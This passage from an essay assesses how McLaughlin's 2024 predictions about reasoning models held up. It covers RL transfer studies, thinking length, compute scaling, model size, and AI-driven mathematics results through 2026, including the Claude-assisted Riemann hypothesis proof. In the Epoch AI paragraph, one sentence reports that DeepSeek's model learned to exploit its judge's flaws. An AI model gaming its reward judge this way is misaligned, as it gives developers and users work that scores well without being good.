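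Some researchers are bringing tree search back into training. *DeepSearch*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that RL with checkable rewards often yields little further improvement after thousands of training steps, because the sampled answers miss important lines of reasoning. Its method uses Monte Carlo tree search during training to explore these lines more systematically.

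## Did the reasoning models bear the prediction out?

In November 2024 McLaughlin published a second essay, *The Problem with Reasoners*. He called o1-style models the most exciting since GPT-4 and wrote that they proved his earlier prediction, but complained that they "suck on problems you should care about".

McLaughlin argued that reasoning models improved only at the kinds of task they trained on, mainly mathematics, code and tests with answer keys. They also stopped thinking after about 10,000 tokens. Making them think longer would take more RL, so users would again have to wait for the next model, a wait that search was meant to avoid. Developers also seemed to have given up on larger models, which he thought were more promising for other tasks. If that continued, he wrote, AI would stay at GPT-4's level in corporate strategy, philosophy, understanding social trends and giving feedback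 on essays.

### Transfer to other subjects

The first complaint arises because o1 learned from checkable answers, which most subjects have few of. At school, McLaughlin had wondered how to train a program to write philosophy essays. A teacher's grades could serve as the reward, but he thought the program would then never surpass the teacher. Reasoning models would therefore be useful outside mathematics and code only if the skills they learned in those subjects carried over.

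McLaughlin's evidence that the reasoning models didn't bear the prediction out was suggestive but thin. In OpenAI's own comparisons, o1-preview, the first public version of o1, did worse than GPT-4o at personal writing and no better at editing text, although it cost six times as much. On EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, the smaller o1-mini only matched GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model. McLaughlin also quoted Nathan Lambert, who said that when he trained models with RL, their scores on normal evaluations "totally tanked".

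McLaughlin then compared an early version of DeepSeek's R1 with Claude 3.5 Haiku, an ordinary model told to reason in short steps. Each wrote a haiku about the singularity, and he couldn't tell their reasoning apart. R1 counted five, seven and five syllables in draft lines that had six, eight and seven. One poem is weak evidence about transfer, and the miscount is an awkward example because a program can count syllables.

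His own experience suggested otherwise. He found o1-preview great at unfamiliar tasks, and explained this by supposing that it was OpenAI's largest model since the original GPT-4. If o1 was no larger than GPT-4o, as Lambert thought likely, its reasoning training may partly explain this ability.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Breaking Barriers*, comparing 18 openly available RL-trained models with the models they started from. Their 16 benchmarks covered mathematics, programming and a third group that included medicine, law and finance. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the areas each model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. But eight of the 18 models got worse even in their own areas, and six improved outside them. One programming model gained 30 points in programming and lost 23 elsewhere.

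The 18 models had different training methods and data, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of one small model in the same way, each on 40,000 problems from a different area: mathematics, programming or other subjects. Overall, no copy improved significantly outside its own area. Training on mathematics did help with programming, but the mathematics and programming copies both got worse on the benchmarks for other subjects. The copy trained on other subjects improved at mathematics but got worse on the benchmarks in its own area. Hu and colleagues suggest that mathematics and programming share a pattern of strict logical steps, whereas questions in law, medicine and finance have less in common with one another.

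These results support McLaughlin's complaint, with some limits. The model in the controlled experiment had already learned to reason by imitating R1, as had seven of the 18 starting models. For these models, the comparison measures only the effect of further RL, not what they gained when they first learned to reason. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training on an ordinary Llama model from Meta, accuracy rose by 6.47 points in mathematics and 1.41 points elsewhere. The largest model in the study had 32 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models have. None of the benchmarks tested writing, the subject of McLaughlin's examples.

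Developers can train models on more subjects instead of relying on transfer. In early 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, argued that RL could work without a formal check wherever good work is easy to recognise. Its example was Paul Grice's 1975 paper "Logic and Conversation", which philosophers widely admire although nobody can prove it correct. This weakens McLaughlin's argument about the teacher, because teachers can often recognise a better essay than they could write. But a model trained this way could learn to exploit its judge's flaws, as DeepSeek's did. Epoch AI found it plausible that reasoning models would greatly improve legal writing and financial modelling. It expected slower progress in work such as video editing, where feedback on each decision is expensive and rare.

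### How long models can think

McLaughlin found that o1-preview and o1-mini typically used about 1,000 tokens of reasoning. The longest examples used about 10,000, which he compared to a few hours of human writing. Stockfish, by contrast, can analyse one position for seconds or months. To reach superintelligence, he wanted AI that could think for the equivalent of centuries.

Models soon took on longer problems. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model attempted that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems under contest conditions, in two sessions of four and a half hours without internet or other tools. The Decoder reported that it scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold. Alexander Wei, an OpenAI researcher, described the progress to Scientific American by how long the problems take people. Up to two years earlier, researchers had often tested models on school exercises that a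 strong mathematician could solve in a second or two. They moved on to contest problems that take about 10 minutes, and then to olympiad problems, for which contestants have an average of 90 minutes each.

A far longer effort followed in August 2026, when Anthropic asked an unreleased Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis. According to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, the model tried 650 ideas that failed and then coordinated about 60 subagents, which were further instances of the model working on parts of the task. It wrote 31 million tokens, about 3,100 times the length of the longest o1 answers McLaughlin had seen. That total covers two sessions and many instances, so it isn't one unbroken chain of thought.

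Agents can take on still longer projects by dividing the work. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, producing computer-checkable proofs of 30,300 theorems. Lean makes the work easier to divide because once it has verified a theorem, other agents can build on the result without rereading the reasoning. The parts of a long business plan can't be verified this way, so these projects don't show that agents can work as long on every kind of task.

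### Did the wait return?

OpenAI's reasoning team told McLaughlin that more RL would let models think longer. He replied that this would defeat the purpose, and feared that a model trained to think for a million tokens might be good only at mathematics.

The team was right that training would help. OpenAI later tested a partly trained model on First Proof, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The training was partly meant to let the model think continuously for many hours. The model solved two of the problems at first and at least three more as training continued, by OpenAI's own assessment. Users had to wait for such improvements, but perhaps not for long. According to *Taking the Bitter Lesson Seriously* (2025), an essay by a former OpenAI researcher, the company's reasoning team was using up its training tasks every few weeks in early 2025 as models mastered them.

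McLaughlin's fear of a model that could only do mathematics looks less justified. OpenAI described its olympiad model as a general-purpose reasoner with no special training for the contest, although that description doesn't establish how well the model wrote.

Extra thinking can also improve a model that has finished training. A chart in OpenAI's o1 announcement shows that using 100 times more inference compute raised the model's score on a high-school mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. Several other reasoning models and tests have shown a similar slope. The improvement is available immediately, but the user pays for it on every question. If an answer costs 10 cents at the lower accuracy, it costs $10 at the higher one.

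The other chart covered training, where 100 times more RL compute raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. Its slope was roughly half that of the first chart, so a rise from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times more RL compute.

At first, developers could still scale up RL without adding much to total compute, because they used so little of it. Suppose RL accounts for 1 unit of compute and pre-training, the training on large amounts of text that comes before it, accounts for 100. Using ten times as much RL then raises the total from 101 to 110, or about 9%. If RL also accounts for 100 units, using ten times as much raises the total from 200 to 1,100, or 5.5 times as much. A chart that xAI showed when it launched Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that its RL compute had already caught up with pre-training. From that point, McLaughlin's objection is stronger, because each further tenfold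 increase in RL requires a far larger training run.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that heavy use of inference could lose developers some of their economies of scale, because they pay for thinking time again with every answer. Epoch AI discussed his argument but doubted that the industry's economics would change for long, because earlier techniques had also let developers trade training for inference and the evidence still favoured spending roughly similar amounts on each.

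### Larger models

McLaughlin had expected GPT-4.5 by December 2023. A year later he wasn't sure it would ever appear. He suspected that large models took so long and cost so much to train that developers got fewer attempts at them. They were also expensive to run, which was hard to justify when a smaller model did about as well on benchmarks.

In February 2025, three months after the essay, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it called its largest model yet. In April it said it would withdraw the model from its developer service because the cheaper GPT-4.1 performed as well or better on many tasks. McLaughlin wrongly doubted that OpenAI would release GPT-4.5, but he was right about why such a model would be hard to keep in use.

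GPT-5 followed in August 2025, but version numbers are a poor guide to model size, and developers rarely publish parameter counts. A larger training run doesn't necessarily produce a larger model either. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 graphics processors, but about half of the computation appears to have gone into RL, judging by xAI's chart.

McLaughlin had asked what the point of longer thinking was if developers needed larger models to make up for its weaknesses. He wanted inference compute to replace training compute one for one, and by that standard o1 was "not the inference-time compute unlock we deserve". The o1 charts suggest that longer thinking can greatly improve a given model's results, but that only training raises the level the model starts from.

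### Superhuman results in mathematics

In his first essay, McLaughlin hoped for superhuman results in narrow domains, and reasoning models have come closest to this in mathematics. A year after AlphaProof's silver medal, OpenAI's model reached gold without Lean, writing its proofs in ordinary language. The Decoder attributes this to advances in RL and a lot of inference compute.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. It therefore fully solved about 6% of all the problems it tried. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, which seem best suited to trying many candidates. Most of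 the others were general proofs.

These results needed a lot of thinking but apparently little guidance. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average at the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert this to 1 million to 20 million tokens, costing $100 to $1,000. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. However, OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of them. It also said that one of the most important results, a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, had not come from its standard procedure.

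An earlier set of results cost even less. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that finding solutions to ten open problems would take about $2,000 worth of tokens in total. People then worked with the same model to prepare the papers. At the other extreme, Quanta Magazine reported that in September 2026 OpenAI used 10,000 agents, directed by its mathematicians, to show that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down.

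The most famous result came on 20 November, when the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and says that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on one line, which determines how closely the prime numbers follow their expected distribution. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day using several proof checkers. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran four checks of his own, including one with a separately written checker, and all four finished without errors (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

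Human guidance played a larger part here than in most of the October results. In Alpöge's account, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he was trying to combine two quite different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude to a similar situation in the full problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him and, among other things, proposed how many times to repeat a central construction. Alpöge's timeline begins with a technique from OpenAI's October release and ends on 16 November.

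In Anthropic's August attempt, people had done little more than encourage the model to keep going, according to Scientific American. The model failed to prove the hypothesis but raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic called this improvement an unintended by-product of the original request. The two attempts can't show how much Alpöge's guidance helped, because the second also drew on mathematics that OpenAI published in between. They also don't separate the effects of better training from those of longer thinking or more attempts.

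People still disagree about whether such ability will spread beyond mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, argues in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that the methods should work for "anything you can definitely test", including improvements to AI itself. Williams says AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The two views are compatible, and both fit McLaughlin's complaint that reasoning models do best where someone can check the answer.

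### Automated AI research

The first essay also asked whether AI research could be automated with the models of 2024. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. It doesn't measure how much faster the research went.

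Computing power may limit that speed. *Taking the Bitter Lesson Seriously* points out that a few agents running pre-training experiments can quickly use up the available processors. Epoch AI predicted in early 2025 that reasoning models would not automate all of AI research within a few years, because much of that research depends on experimental results.
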